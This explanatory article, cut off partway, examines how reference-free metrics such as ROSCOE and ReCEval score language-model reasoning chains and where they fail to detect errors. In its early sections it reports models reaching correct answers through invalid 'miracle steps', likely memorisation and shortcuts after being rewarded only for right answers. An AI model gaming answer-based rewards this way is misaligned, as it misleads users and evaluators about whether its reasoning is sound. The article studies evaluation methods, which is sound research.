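# Checking reference-free reasoning-chain metrics against human error labels

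## What these metrics score, and why they need checking against people

Large language models usually work through a problem in written steps before they answer it. These steps, each usually one sentence, form a reasoning chain. Since 2022, researchers have published automatic metrics that grade such chains. A reference-free metric grades a chain using only the problem and the chain itself, with no human-written solution for comparison, which makes it practical to run on thousands of chains. The score should drop when the reasoning goes wrong, but it is hard to tell from the formula whether it does, and for which mistakes. Researchers therefore have people mark the errors in a set of chains and compare the marks with the scores.

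Take a very easy problem and a bad solution to it:

> A shop has 12 apples. It sells 5, then receives 8. How many apples does it have now?
>
> Step 1: The shop had 12 apples and sold 5, so it has 7 left.
>
> Step 2: Fresh apples sell faster.
>
> Step 3: 7 + 8 = 16, so the shop has 16 apples.

Step 1 is right. Step 2 has no support in the problem and doesn't help solve it. The sum in step 3 is wrong, since 7 + 8 is 15.

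### Grading by the final answer

Checking the answer would catch the error in this chain. But if the question had been whether the shop now has more than ten apples, the same three steps, including the wrong sum, would have led to a correct "yes".

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected real cases of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The cases came from a small mathematics model that had been rewarded in training only for right answers, and four annotators sorted them into six patterns. In one, the model finds x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value, so the final answer is still correct. In another, it cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. The "miracle steps" of the title are confused lines of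 working followed by the right expression with no derivation. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembers some answers from its training data. When they made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other patterns. This difference is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

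Solutions that reach a correct final answer contain faulty steps much more often when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% of those to competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to two sets of olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, respectively). The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. They also exclude about 30% of the material, which the team discarded because three experts could not agree on it.

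In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted solutions that relied on a shortcut, meaning a guess, a numerical search, or a formula asserted from memory where the problem calls for a derivation. Among answers marked correct, GPT-4.1 had the highest share that relied on a shortcut, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

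Those rates come from an automatic detector, a panel of language models. On a sample of about 300 solutions, the panel agreed with subject experts 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that they had cleared. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. At those error rates, however, this holds only if at least about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut. Below that level, false alarms outnumber misses and the detector overcounts. The false-alarm rate probably varies, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems. The exact figures for the stronger models are therefore uncertain.

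A shortcut need not contain a false step. One problem in the study gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the primes. Whether this is bad reasoning depends on what the problem was meant to test. A metric that checks only for false or unsupported steps can't detect this kind of shortcut.

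Grading by the answer can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting sound reasoning, as when a model derives 15 correctly and then copies down 16. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that reports no results yet, sorts solutions into four groups by whether the reasoning is right and whether the answer is right. Sound reasoning with a wrong answer seems to be rare, at least in mathematics: Zheng and colleagues found this in fewer than 1% of their solutions. Bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer is the larger problem, and the correct answer makes the bad reasoning harder to spot. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes a test in which the model Gemini 3 Flash detected human-labelled errors in 93.5% of flawed solutions with a wrong answer, but in only 83% of those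 with a right one.

### Grading against a written solution

The obvious remedy, measuring how closely the model's chain follows a written correct solution, can penalize valid reasoning that takes a different route. For the apples, a teacher might write 12 − 5 = 7, then 7 + 8 = 15, while a pupil who adds first writes 12 + 8 = 20, then 20 − 5 = 15. The pupil's solution is equally valid, but it will score lower because the number 20 appears nowhere in the teacher's version.

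Harder problems can have a very large number of valid reasoning paths. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a set of 1,379 problems in higher-order logic, has a mean of about 192 paths per problem. According to the paper, a single reference may penalise correct derivations that differ from it, so the benchmark uses a set of minimal derivations for each problem.

Outside formal logic, people have to find the alternative solutions. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) presents 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems, for which eight experts prepared step-by-step reference solutions. They supplied a second solution for 72 of the problems and a third for 14. In one problem, the solver must find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. This can be done by computing a cross product for each mass and adding the results, or by building the inertia tensor and multiplying it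 by the angular velocity. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, used a method close to the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro used one close to the second, and both got the right answer. Across the problems with several references, the same chain could score very differently depending on which valid solution it was compared with, so the benchmark keeps the best match. This is fairer, but it requires much more expert work and helps only chains that follow a solution the experts thought of in advance.

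*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) gives the same two reasons for doing without references, cost and the lack of a unique correct chain.

### From text metrics to reasoning metrics

Automatic scores for generated text long predate reasoning chains. ROUGE (2004) counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore (2020) compares the vectors a language model assigns to the words, and BARTScore (2021) uses the probability a model assigns to one text given the other as input. Such metrics suit summarisation and translation, where a good output as a whole resembles some other text.

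Similarity to a reference text is a poor guide to whether reasoning is correct, since "7 + 8 = 16" and "7 + 8 = 15" differ by only one digit. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) also object in *ROSCOE* that older metrics compare whole texts and do not assess individual steps. Their suite, released by Meta AI in December 2022, was the first designed to grade reasoning chains without a reference. Its scores fall into four families: semantic alignment, semantic similarity, logical inference and language coherence. Some scores, including those for missing and redundant steps, still need a reference chain.

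ReCEval followed in April 2023 from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Prasad and colleagues treat a chain as an informal proof and check whether each step follows from what came before (correctness) and helps towards the answer (informativeness). From late 2023, a simpler approach competed with ROSCOE and ReCEval. *SocREval* (2023) prompts a general language model to grade the chain directly. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) still uses ROSCOE to evaluate model reasoning, so it still matters whether ROSCOE's scores measure what their names suggest.

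### What each score should pick up in the apple chain

ROSCOE and ReCEval use three kinds of measurement. Before looking at any data, it helps to work out by hand how each should respond to the two bad steps.

**Embedding similarity.** A sentence model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. "The shop sold five apples" and "Customers bought five apples from the shop" should score close to 1, and either one compared with "The Moon orbits the Earth" should score much lower. Without a reference, one can compare each step with the sentences of the problem. Step 1 repeats the shop, the apples and both numbers, so it should score high. Step 2 should score lower, though perhaps not by much, because it is still about apples and selling. The score probably won't reveal the wrong sum in step 3, because replacing 16 with 15 barely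 changes the sentence and so should not move its vector far. Shukla and colleagues note that cosine distance can also place contradictory claims close together.

**Entailment.** An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. "The shop sold 5 apples" entails "The shop sold some apples", contradicts "The shop sold nothing" and is neutral to "The shop also sells pears". Step 2 is neutral, since nothing in the problem supports or excludes it. Its score depends on which of the three probabilities the metric uses. ROSCOE's logical scores use only the probability of contradiction, so they should not penalize an irrelevant remark. One of ReCEval's correctness scores uses the probability of entailment between the claims inside a step,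 so it is low when a conclusion is merely neutral to its premises. Prasad and colleagues designed it this way to catch unsupported claims.

The score for step 3 is harder to predict. An entailment model that could add would reject 16, but these classifiers are trained on pairs of sentences, not on arithmetic. ROSCOE also compares a step with one sentence of the problem at a time, and no single sentence rules out 16, because the error shows only when 7 and 8 are added.

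**Information gain** measures how much a step raises a model's probability of producing the chain's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model gives "16" a probability of 5% before it reads a step and 20% afterwards, the gain is positive; if the probability stays at 5%, the gain is zero. Step 2 should have a gain near zero, which is right for a useless remark. Step 3 should have the largest gain despite its arithmetic error, because it contains the chain's final answer. Step 1 may even score lower because it is correct, since a model that knows 7 apples remain and can add has reason to expect 15, not 16.

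In theory, then, the irrelevant remark should lower at least two of the three measurements, and the arithmetic error may lower none. A person reading the chain would consider the arithmetic error worse, because it makes the answer wrong while the remark is harmless.

### Checking the scores against labels

Predictions like these can easily be wrong. Sentence models and entailment models learn from large datasets, and an error may change their outputs for reasons nobody foresaw, while one that looks obvious may have no effect. Meta-evaluation tests a metric by comparing its scores with more trustworthy labels. For instance, annotators might read 200 chains and mark an arithmetic error in 80 of them. The researchers would then check whether those 80 tend to score lower than the rest.

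Golovneva and colleagues used two sources of labels. Five expert annotators marked errors in chains that models had written, and a program inserted errors into chains known to be correct. The team then used a rank correlation to measure how strongly lower scores were associated with errors. Prasad and colleagues adopted this procedure and reused the human labels for two of the five annotated datasets. Reference-free metrics save the labour of writing solutions, but checking them against human labels brings back part of that labour. This check is needed once per metric rather than once per problem, provided the result holds for new models and new kinds of problem.

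The labels are also open to dispute. Golovneva and colleagues distinguish nine types of error, and step 3 is clearly their "arithmetic" type. Step 2 could be a "hallucination", which they define as irrelevant or wrong information that the problem does not provide. It could also be a "redundancy", which is information that may be factual but is not needed for the answer. Two careful annotators might choose different labels, and their choice would affect how well a metric appears to detect either type.

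A validation needs to show which errors lower the score and how often a lower score means a worse chain. A metric may respond strongly to irrelevant remarks and hardly at all to arithmetic errors, and a single average over both would hide the difference. A metric may also rank chains in the wrong order. For example, one version of the apple chain could omit step 2 but keep the wrong sum, ending in 16, while another keeps step 2 but corrects the sum, ending in 15. Nearly everyone would call the second version better, even though it rambles slightly, but a similarity score would quite possibly rank it below the first.

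## Computing similarity and contradiction scores: ROSCOE

ROSCOE produces 18 scores and no overall grade. Golovneva and colleagues scale every score to between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Seven of the scores need a reference solution. The other eleven, which are spread across all four of the suite's groups, do not.

### Semantic alignment

The first task is to split the chain into steps, h_1 to h_N, and the problem, including the question, into sentences, s_1 to s_T. In the chains that Golovneva and colleagues gave to annotators, a step ended at each sentence-ending full stop. This rule is convenient, but Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that simple rules can produce steps of inconsistent size. If a model wrote the first step of the apple chain as "The shop had 12 apples and sold 5. It has 7 left.", the chain would have four steps,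 and every average over steps would change even though the reasoning had not.

A sentence model then turns each step and each problem sentence into a vector. For each step, ROSCOE computes the cosine with every sentence of the problem, keeps the highest one, and rescales it from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1:

r-align(h_i, s) = [1 + max_j cos(h_i, s_j)] / 2

Only the best match counts, so if a step uses one sentence of a long problem, being unlike the other sentences does not lower its score. Because of the rescaling, a completely unrelated step, with a cosine of 0, still gets 0.5.

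Here is the calculation for the apple chain. The cosines are invented for illustration, and no model produced them.

| Step | "A shop has 12 apples." | "It sells 5, then receives 8." | "How many apples does it have now?" | r-align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 apples, sold 5, 7 left | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2. Fresh apples sell faster | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3. 7 + 8 = 16 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

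**Faithfulness-Step** is the average of the last column:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σ_i r-align(h_i, s)

For the apples example, this gives (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.85) / 3, or about 0.817. Golovneva and colleagues intend low scores to identify chains that misread the problem or are vague or irrelevant. Lee and Hockenmaier note that elsewhere in the field, "faithfulness" can also mean that a chain reflects the model's actual internal reasoning, which ROSCOE's score does not measure. A variant, Faithfulness-Token, adds the same comparison for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and averages over steps and tokens together.

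A chain could score well on faithfulness by discussing one sentence of the problem and ignoring the rest. **Info-Step** therefore also runs the comparison in the other direction, matching each problem sentence with the most similar step, and averages the two results:

Info-Step = ½ [(1/T) Σ_t r-align(s_t, h) + (1/N) Σ_i r-align(h_i, s)]

The best matches for the three problem sentences, one per column of the table, are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60. These rescale to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, which average 0.833. Info-Step is the average of 0.833 and 0.817, or 0.825. If the chain had never mentioned the delivery of 8 apples, the middle column would have lowered the score.

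The last reference-free score in this group, **Repetition-Token**, compares the chain with itself. For each pair of steps, it matches every token of the later step with the most similar token of the earlier one and averages these alignments over the later step. It then finds the pair with the highest average and subtracts that average from 1:

Repetition-Token = 1 − max_{i>j} [average over the tokens of h_i of r-align(token, h_j)]

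A step that repeats an earlier one word for word brings the score to about 0.

### Semantic similarity

The two reference-free scores in this group use one vector for a longer stretch of text. **Info-Chain** has the same purpose as Info-Step but embeds the whole chain as one text and the whole problem as another:

Info-Chain = [1 + cos(h, s)] / 2

The score has no per-step components, so a low value does not show where a chain went wrong. It can still change with the order of the steps, because a sentence model processes the chain as continuous text.

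**Repetition-Step** compares the vectors of whole steps instead of tokens:

Repetition-Step = [1 − max_{i>j} cos(h_i, h_j)] / 2

If the most similar pair in the apple chain, steps 1 and 3, had a hypothetical cosine of 0.70, the score would be 0.15, even though the chain repeats nothing. The nominal range is a poor guide to what counts as a good score, because a chain of entirely unrelated steps gets 0.5, and the score reaches 1 only if every pair of steps has exactly opposite vectors.

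Correct arithmetic solutions often contain similar steps. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, Mary has 2 plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more and gives away one from each ledge. The model correctly calculates 80 plants, then 98, then 40 to give away, then 58 left, without repeating a step. The solution's Repetition-Step score was 0.001, as low as the scores of chains with real repetitions, because its steps all have the same structure and mention potted plants.

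### Logical inference

The third group uses an entailment model to estimate p_contr, the probability that one sentence contradicts another. **Self-Consistency** compares each step with every earlier step, and **Source-Consistency** compares each step with every sentence of the problem:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max_{i>j} p_contr(h_i, h_j)

Source-Consistency = 1 − max_{i,j} p_contr(h_i, s_j)

Both contradiction scores use the pair with the highest contradiction probability, whereas the faithfulness scores take an average. Golovneva and colleagues reason that a contradiction anywhere in the chain means the whole argument has failed. An average would hide that contradiction. For example, a chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs of steps, so if one pair has a contradiction probability of 0.9 and all the others have 0, the maximum is 0.9 but the average is below 0.005.

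Averaging suits similarity to the problem better, because good reasoning includes statements that are not in the problem. One chain from ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, reads "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." The first two sentences come from the puzzle, and the third is the conclusion. Golovneva and colleagues report a Faithfulness-Step of 0.740, the lowest among the puzzle chains without inserted errors, and attribute it to the last sentence. A score based on the worst step would have been even lower.

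Both choices make the scores depend on length. With the average, an irrelevant step lowers the score less in a longer chain. If its alignment is 0.3 below the rest, it lowers the average by 0.1 in a three-step chain and by 0.015 in a twenty-step chain. With the maximum, longer chains get lower scores even when they contain no mistakes. If the entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction for 1% of harmless pairs, independently of one another, the chance of a false alarm in Self-Consistency is 3% for a three-step chain, which has three pairs, and 85% for a twenty-step chain, which has 190. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, but that is still a reason for caution when comparing the consistency scores of short and long chains.

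The apple chain shows how such a false alarm might arise. Suppose the contradiction probabilities between steps are 0.02 for steps 1 and 2, 0.01 for steps 2 and 3, and 0.30 for steps 1 and 3, since "it has 7 left" and "the shop has 16 apples" seem somewhat inconsistent. Self-Consistency is then 0.70. Suppose also that the highest contradiction probability between the steps and the problem is 0.60, for "the shop has 16 apples" against "A shop has 12 apples". Source-Consistency is then 0.40. This score doesn't show that the metric detected the bad sum, because a correct third step, ending in "the shop has 15 apples", would conflict with "A shop has 12 apples" just as much. The two sentences describe different moments, and the formula compares them without the sale and the delivery in between.

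The entailment model can also miss real contradictions. In one of Golovneva and colleagues' examples, the situation describes people standing in line for beer and curry, and the claim to check is that people are standing in line. The reasoning chain includes the statement that they are "not just standing in line", and its final answer is that the situation does not support the claim. The annotators marked this as a factual error, but its Source-Consistency score was 0.976.

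### Language coherence

The fourth group measures fluency. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here GPT-2 Large. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. ROSCOE inverts it so that a higher score is better:

Perplexity-Chain = 1 / PPL(h)

Perplexity-Step = 1 / [(1/N) Σ_i PPL(h_i)]

Perplexity-Chain gives the language model all the earlier steps as context for each token, while Perplexity-Step gives it only the earlier tokens of the same step. Perplexity-Step is the reciprocal of the steps' average perplexity, so one odd step can dominate it. Steps with perplexities of 20, 20 and 200 average 80 and score 0.0125, but without the third step the score would be 0.05. A repeated step can raise Perplexity-Chain, because text that has already appeared is easy to predict. Golovneva and colleagues saw this in several of their datasets.

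**Grammar** averages, over all steps, the probability a separate classifier gives that the step is grammatically acceptable. The classifier gave 0.053 to "One raise to any power be one, so our answer be 1" and 0.982 to a solution from which a program had removed the verb "find". It also gives low scores to grammatical sentences that sound unnatural.

Like Self-Consistency and the two repetition scores, the three scores in this group use no information about the problem. Pairing a chain with the wrong problem would therefore leave six of the eleven scores unchanged. Only Info-Step, Info-Chain, Source-Consistency and the two faithfulness scores could reveal the mismatch.

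### Training the embedding model

Every alignment and similarity score depends on the model that produces the sentence vectors, which are compared by cosine. Golovneva and colleagues start from *SimCSE*, which Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) trained with contrastive learning. Its supervised version learns to place a sentence's vector close to that of a sentence it entails (a positive) and far from that of a similarly worded sentence that contradicts it (a hard negative). This training already makes the cosine somewhat more sensitive to meaning.

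ROSCOE's version applies the same method to reasoning. The positive pair is a problem and its correct chain. The hard negative pairs the same problem with a chain in which a program has inserted an error, such as a negated step or a replaced number. Training lowers a loss that is small when the problem is closer to its own correct chain than to the corrupted chains and the other problems' chains in the same batch. The loss divides each cosine by a temperature of 0.05 before taking exponentials, so raising a chain's cosine by 0.1 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4.

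The training data came from seven datasets of logic, mathematics and commonsense questions. Golovneva and colleagues drew 500,000 samples from each with replacement, so that a set with 1,840 problems counted as much as one with 272,430. They trained for five epochs in batches of 64. Every 100 steps they measured, on held-out examples, how much closer the problems were to the correct chains than to the corrupted ones, and they kept the version that scored best. Meta published the model on Hugging Face as *roscoe-512-roberta-base*, and its model card describes the same training procedure.

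The model was fine-tuned on whole chains, but Faithfulness-Step, Info-Step and Repetition-Step use its vectors for single steps. Golovneva and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning helped with whole chains but may have damaged the representation of individual words and sentences. They also computed the scores with two other models, SimCSE before fine-tuning and a general sentence model called all-mpnet-base-v2. Each embedding score therefore has three versions, and a reported value is hard to interpret unless the report names the model.

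### Errors that the formulas miss

A step copied from the problem has a cosine of 1 with its source, so its alignment is perfect. A solution to the apple problem that only restated the problem's three sentences would score 1 on Faithfulness-Step, Info-Step and Info-Chain, and any real solution would score lower. Language models do write chains like this. When asked which event came first in a Russian campaign against the fortress of Azov, GPT-3 reproduced most of the passage it was given. Annotators marked the chain as redundant, but its Info-Step score was 0.966.

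A chain that reuses the problem's wording can also score high while misusing its facts. In one problem, the task is to find the price of a delivery with two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies. The model adds up the prices of only one of each item, then applies the delivery fee and the tip. Almost everything in the chain comes from the problem, and its Faithfulness-Token score of 0.801 was among the highest in the dataset.

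True facts from outside the problem present the opposite difficulty. "A foot has 12 inches" may be essential to a solution, but the step will align poorly if the problem never mentions inches. ROSCOE's reference-based Hallucination score handles this by multiplying a step's distance from the problem by its distance from the reference solution. The product is large only if the step is far from both, so a useful outside fact keeps it small if the reference also contains that fact. Without a reference, alignment with the problem alone cannot distinguish the useful fact from the remark about fresh apples.

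Even reasoning that stays within the text can align poorly with it. One story describes wrapping a tie for Father's Day, and the claim to check is that the present was for Christmas. The chain "The answer is incorrect, because it was Father's Day" is right, but its Faithfulness-Step was 0.635. Another chain in the same dataset, about a person cooking an omelette, scored 0.776 despite mentioning a nurse who appears nowhere in the story. The two problems differ, so the comparison is loose, but filtering the dataset by this score would discard the correct chain first.

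A changed digit is a harder case, because whether the score detects it depends on the sentence model as well as the formula. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers gave an investor's stake as 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa, from which ROSCOE's embedding model descends, reached 50.8% on whole numbers up to 999. The test is somewhat harder than ROSCOE's task, since a model must also represent "over 15%" properly. None of the 13 models had ROSCOE's fine-tuning, which included changed numbers among its hard negatives. Golovneva and colleagues found that the scores responded much more strongly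 to inserted number errors after this fine-tuning, but the improvement may not extend to mistakes that models make on their own.

In the apple chain, suppose that correcting 16 to 15 raises the highest cosine of step 3 from 0.70 to 0.71. Faithfulness-Step then rises from 0.817 to 0.818. Golovneva and colleagues fixed the random seed because their embedding scores otherwise varied by about 0.01, several times this difference. Deleting the harmless remark in step 2 instead, and keeping the wrong sum, raises the score to 0.875. With these invented cosines, the chain with the wrong answer scores higher than the chain with the remark and the right answer. No correction to step 3 could reverse this order, because even a perfect alignment of 1 for that step would raise the longer chain's score only to 0.867.

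Negation is a similar test, since it also changes little of the wording. In a chain about moon phases, a program negated the opening statement, which came from the problem, and the result scored 0.542 on Info-Chain. In a chain about hunting, it negated the conclusion, so that an animal population falls to zero and the animal "will not be extinct". This chain scored 0.983. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the high score to the negated conclusion sharing little wording with the problem. Missing an error in the conclusion is a serious weakness, because that is usually the part of a chain that people care about most.

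Some errors cannot lower certain scores, whichever sentence model is used. Shuffling the steps doesn't change Faithfulness-Step, Info-Step or Repetition-Step, because averages and maxima don't depend on order and the cosine is symmetric. Deleting a necessary step can never lower Repetition-Step, Self-Consistency or Source-Consistency, because it only removes pairs from the search for the worst one. A chain that skips steps therefore has an advantage on these three scores over one that includes them.

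The consistency scores don't penalize neutral steps, some of which are more harmful than the remark about fresh apples. If the apple chain contained the sentence "The shop then throws away 3 apples," that step would have no basis in the problem and would change the answer. But an accurate entailment model would label it neutral, so neither score would penalize it. Some papers still use ROSCOE as a baseline, and one of them, *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, lists "logical validity" among the things ROSCOE captures.

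The description in that 2026 paper overstates what ROSCOE tests. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish two definitions of a valid step. The stronger requires the earlier steps to entail it, and the weaker requires only that they not contradict it. ROSCOE's formulas test only the weaker condition, which the step about the three discarded apples meets.

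## Computing entailment and information-gain scores: ReCEval

ReCEval tests the stronger condition as part of correctness, the first of the two properties it measures. Prasad and colleagues call a step correct if it makes a valid inference from information in the step itself, the earlier steps and the problem. They call a step informative if it adds something new that helps derive the answer the chain gives.

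A step can be correct or informative without being both. In the apple problem, "12 is an even number" would be correct but useless, while "12 − 5 = 8" attempts a necessary calculation but gets it wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier sort existing criteria for judging steps into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and note that one step can fail several at once. ReCEval's correctness overlaps with groundedness and validity, and its informativeness is close to utility.

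### Splitting a step into claims

A single step often makes several claims, and ReCEval's name for each of them is a reasoning content unit, or RCU. To find the units, Prasad and colleagues use semantic role labelling, a standard technique that finds the verbs in a sentence and works out who did what to whom. They then class each unit as a premise or a conclusion. The first step of the apple chain, "The shop had 12 apples and sold 5, so it has 7 left", has three verbs and should yield three units:

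- The shop had 12 apples (premise).
- The shop sold 5 (premise).
- The shop has 7 left (conclusion).

Mathematical writing is harder to split this way. The equation "7 + 8 = 16" contains no verb, so a tool that looks for verbs may drop it or attach it to a neighbouring claim. The scores would then apply to a different inference from the one written.

### Entailment within a step, contradiction between steps

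Intra-step correctness is the probability that the premises of a step, P_i, taken together, entail its conclusion, c_i:

intra-correct(i) = p_entail(P_i, c_i)

The probability comes from an off-the-shelf entailment model that MoritzLaurer shared as *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli*. The name includes the five sentence-pair datasets used to train it. Because the model needs no further training, the score can be used on a new kind of problem immediately, though it isn't guaranteed to work there.

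Inter-step correctness compares the conclusion with what came before. The formula takes the highest contradiction probability between c_i and any r, where r is a sentence of the problem or the conclusion of an earlier step:

inter-correct(i) = 1 − max_r p_contr(r, c_i)

This is close to ROSCOE's two consistency scores, but it compares conclusions instead of whole steps.

The two formulas treat neutral conclusions in opposite ways. Suppose the premises are "The shop had 7 apples left" and "The shop received 8 more", and an entailment model gives three possible conclusions the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

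| Conclusion | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Entailment score | 1 − contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop has 15 apples | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The shop is making a profit | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| The shop received nothing | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The profit claim has no support, yet it gets the same score as the correct sum under a contradiction test. That score is 1 − p_contr, which equals p_entail + p_neutral because the three probabilities add up to 1, so a neutral conclusion gets the maximum score.

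Entailment is a reasonable requirement within a step, where the premises are taken together, but not between steps. The between-step formula, like ROSCOE's, takes the earlier sentences one at a time, and no single one entails that the shop has 15 apples. A pairwise entailment test would reject nearly every step that combines two facts, as most useful steps do.

Even combined, the two correctness scores don't check whether a premise has any support. For example, a model might make up a premise and write, "All 8 of the new apples are rotten, so the shop can't sell them." Both scores should still be high, because the conclusion follows from the premise and doesn't contradict anything in the problem.

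### Pointwise V-information

An entailment model can also be too strict. One that has never learned arithmetic may label "The shop has 7 left" neutral to "The shop had 12 apples" and "The shop sold 5", giving a correct step a low score. ReCEval therefore offers a relaxed version of intra-step correctness, which measures how much more probable the conclusion becomes when a language model is given the premises. This version uses pointwise V-information (PVI), as does the informativeness score.

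If a step raises a model's probability for an answer from 0.2 to 0.5, its information gain is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms, the same change is 1.32 bits. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 gives −0.92 nats. Only the ratio matters, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 also gives 0.92 nats.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced PVI to measure how hard individual examples are for a given kind of model. The V stands for a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that fine-tuning can produce. To show why the measure is needed, they give the example of an encrypted film review. In Shannon's information theory, it contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A real model can't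 use that information. V-information measures only the information that models in the chosen family can extract.

For an input x and an output y, the definition uses two models fine-tuned from the same starting point:

PVI(x → y) = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y)

The model g′ learns to predict outputs from inputs, while g learns to predict them from an empty input, ∅, and so learns only how common each output is. PVI is negative when g′ gives an example's output a lower probability than g does, which can happen when the example is mislabeled. The average PVI over the whole distribution can't be negative.

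For the relaxed correctness score, the premises are the input and the conclusion is the output:

intra-correct-PVI(i) = PVI(P_i → c_i)

Longer sentences have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so Prasad and colleagues normalise the log-probabilities by length.

Relaxing the test also lets in some bad inferences. Leaving the length correction aside, suppose that with no input the model gives "The shop has 15 apples" and "The shop has 16 apples" a probability of 0.001 each. With the premises about 7 apples and a delivery of 8, it gives them 0.2 and 0.02. The PVI is ln 200 = 5.3 for the right conclusion and ln 20 = 3.0 for the wrong one. The right conclusion scores higher, but the wrong one still has a clearly positive score because the premises make almost any sentence about the shop's apples more probable. Unlike an entailment probability, PVI has no fixed scale from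 0 to 1, so someone who saw only the 3.0 could not tell that the sum was wrong.

### The training that PVI needs

Prasad and colleagues compute PVI with T5-large, a general text-to-text model that they fine-tune on a set of correct chains. Their published code loads separate models g and g′ for the relaxed correctness score and a third for information gain. They also tried GPT-3.5 inside the framework. ReCEval is reference-free in that it needs no written solution to the problem being scored, but its PVI scores depend on written solutions to other problems of the same kind.

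A score's meaning also depends on the training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" should have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, even with the same type of model. A gain of 0.5 nats from a model trained on grade-school mathematics is therefore not comparable with the same gain from one trained on science questions, and a threshold chosen on one dataset may be useless on the other.

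PVI values also depend on the choice of model and how long it is trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI values from different models on the same examples. The correlations were above 0.80 on SNLI, a large entailment dataset, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. After ten passes through SNLI, the usable information was at its lowest for all four models tested, while their accuracy had declined only slightly. The models were assigning lower probabilities to the right labels well before they started to predict wrong ones, so someone who monitors only accuracy while training a PVI model could miss the change.

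*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) proposes estimating PVI by giving a model examples in its prompt, which would avoid fine-tuning. The estimates would still depend on the examples.

### Information gain

To measure informativeness, Prasad and colleagues compute the PVI of step s_i for the chain's predicted answer, â, given the earlier steps:

info-gain(i) = PVI(s_i → â | s_1 … s_{i−1}) = log g[s_1 … s_i](â) − log g[s_1 … s_{i−1}](â)

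The information-gain score needs only one model because both inputs are prefixes of the same chain. In their experiments, Prasad and colleagues use the two preceding steps as context, so a step that repeats something from further back could look new.

The probability of an answer can't exceed 1, so a step's maximum information gain depends on the probability the model already assigns to the answer. The maximum gain is 0.69 nats if that probability is 0.5, but only 0.05 if it is 0.95. On an easy problem, where the model can guess the answer from the start, every step of a good solution may therefore look uninformative. A step that checks the result at the end may look uninformative for the same reason.

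Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed *REV*, a similar score for whole explanations, meant to penalise those that merely repeat the answer. They also fine-tuned T5-large, using human-written explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", then "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" explains nothing. REV uses such a sentence as its baseline and counts only what an explanation adds to it. On one set of commonsense questions, REV gave these empty explanations low scores, while two older metrics based on accuracy gave them high scores.

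ReCEval's formula lacks this safeguard because its baseline is the earlier steps, not a sentence that already contains the answer. A chain of aimless remarks that ends "so the answer is 16" could have a very large gain at its last step without any reasoning.

### From steps to the whole chain

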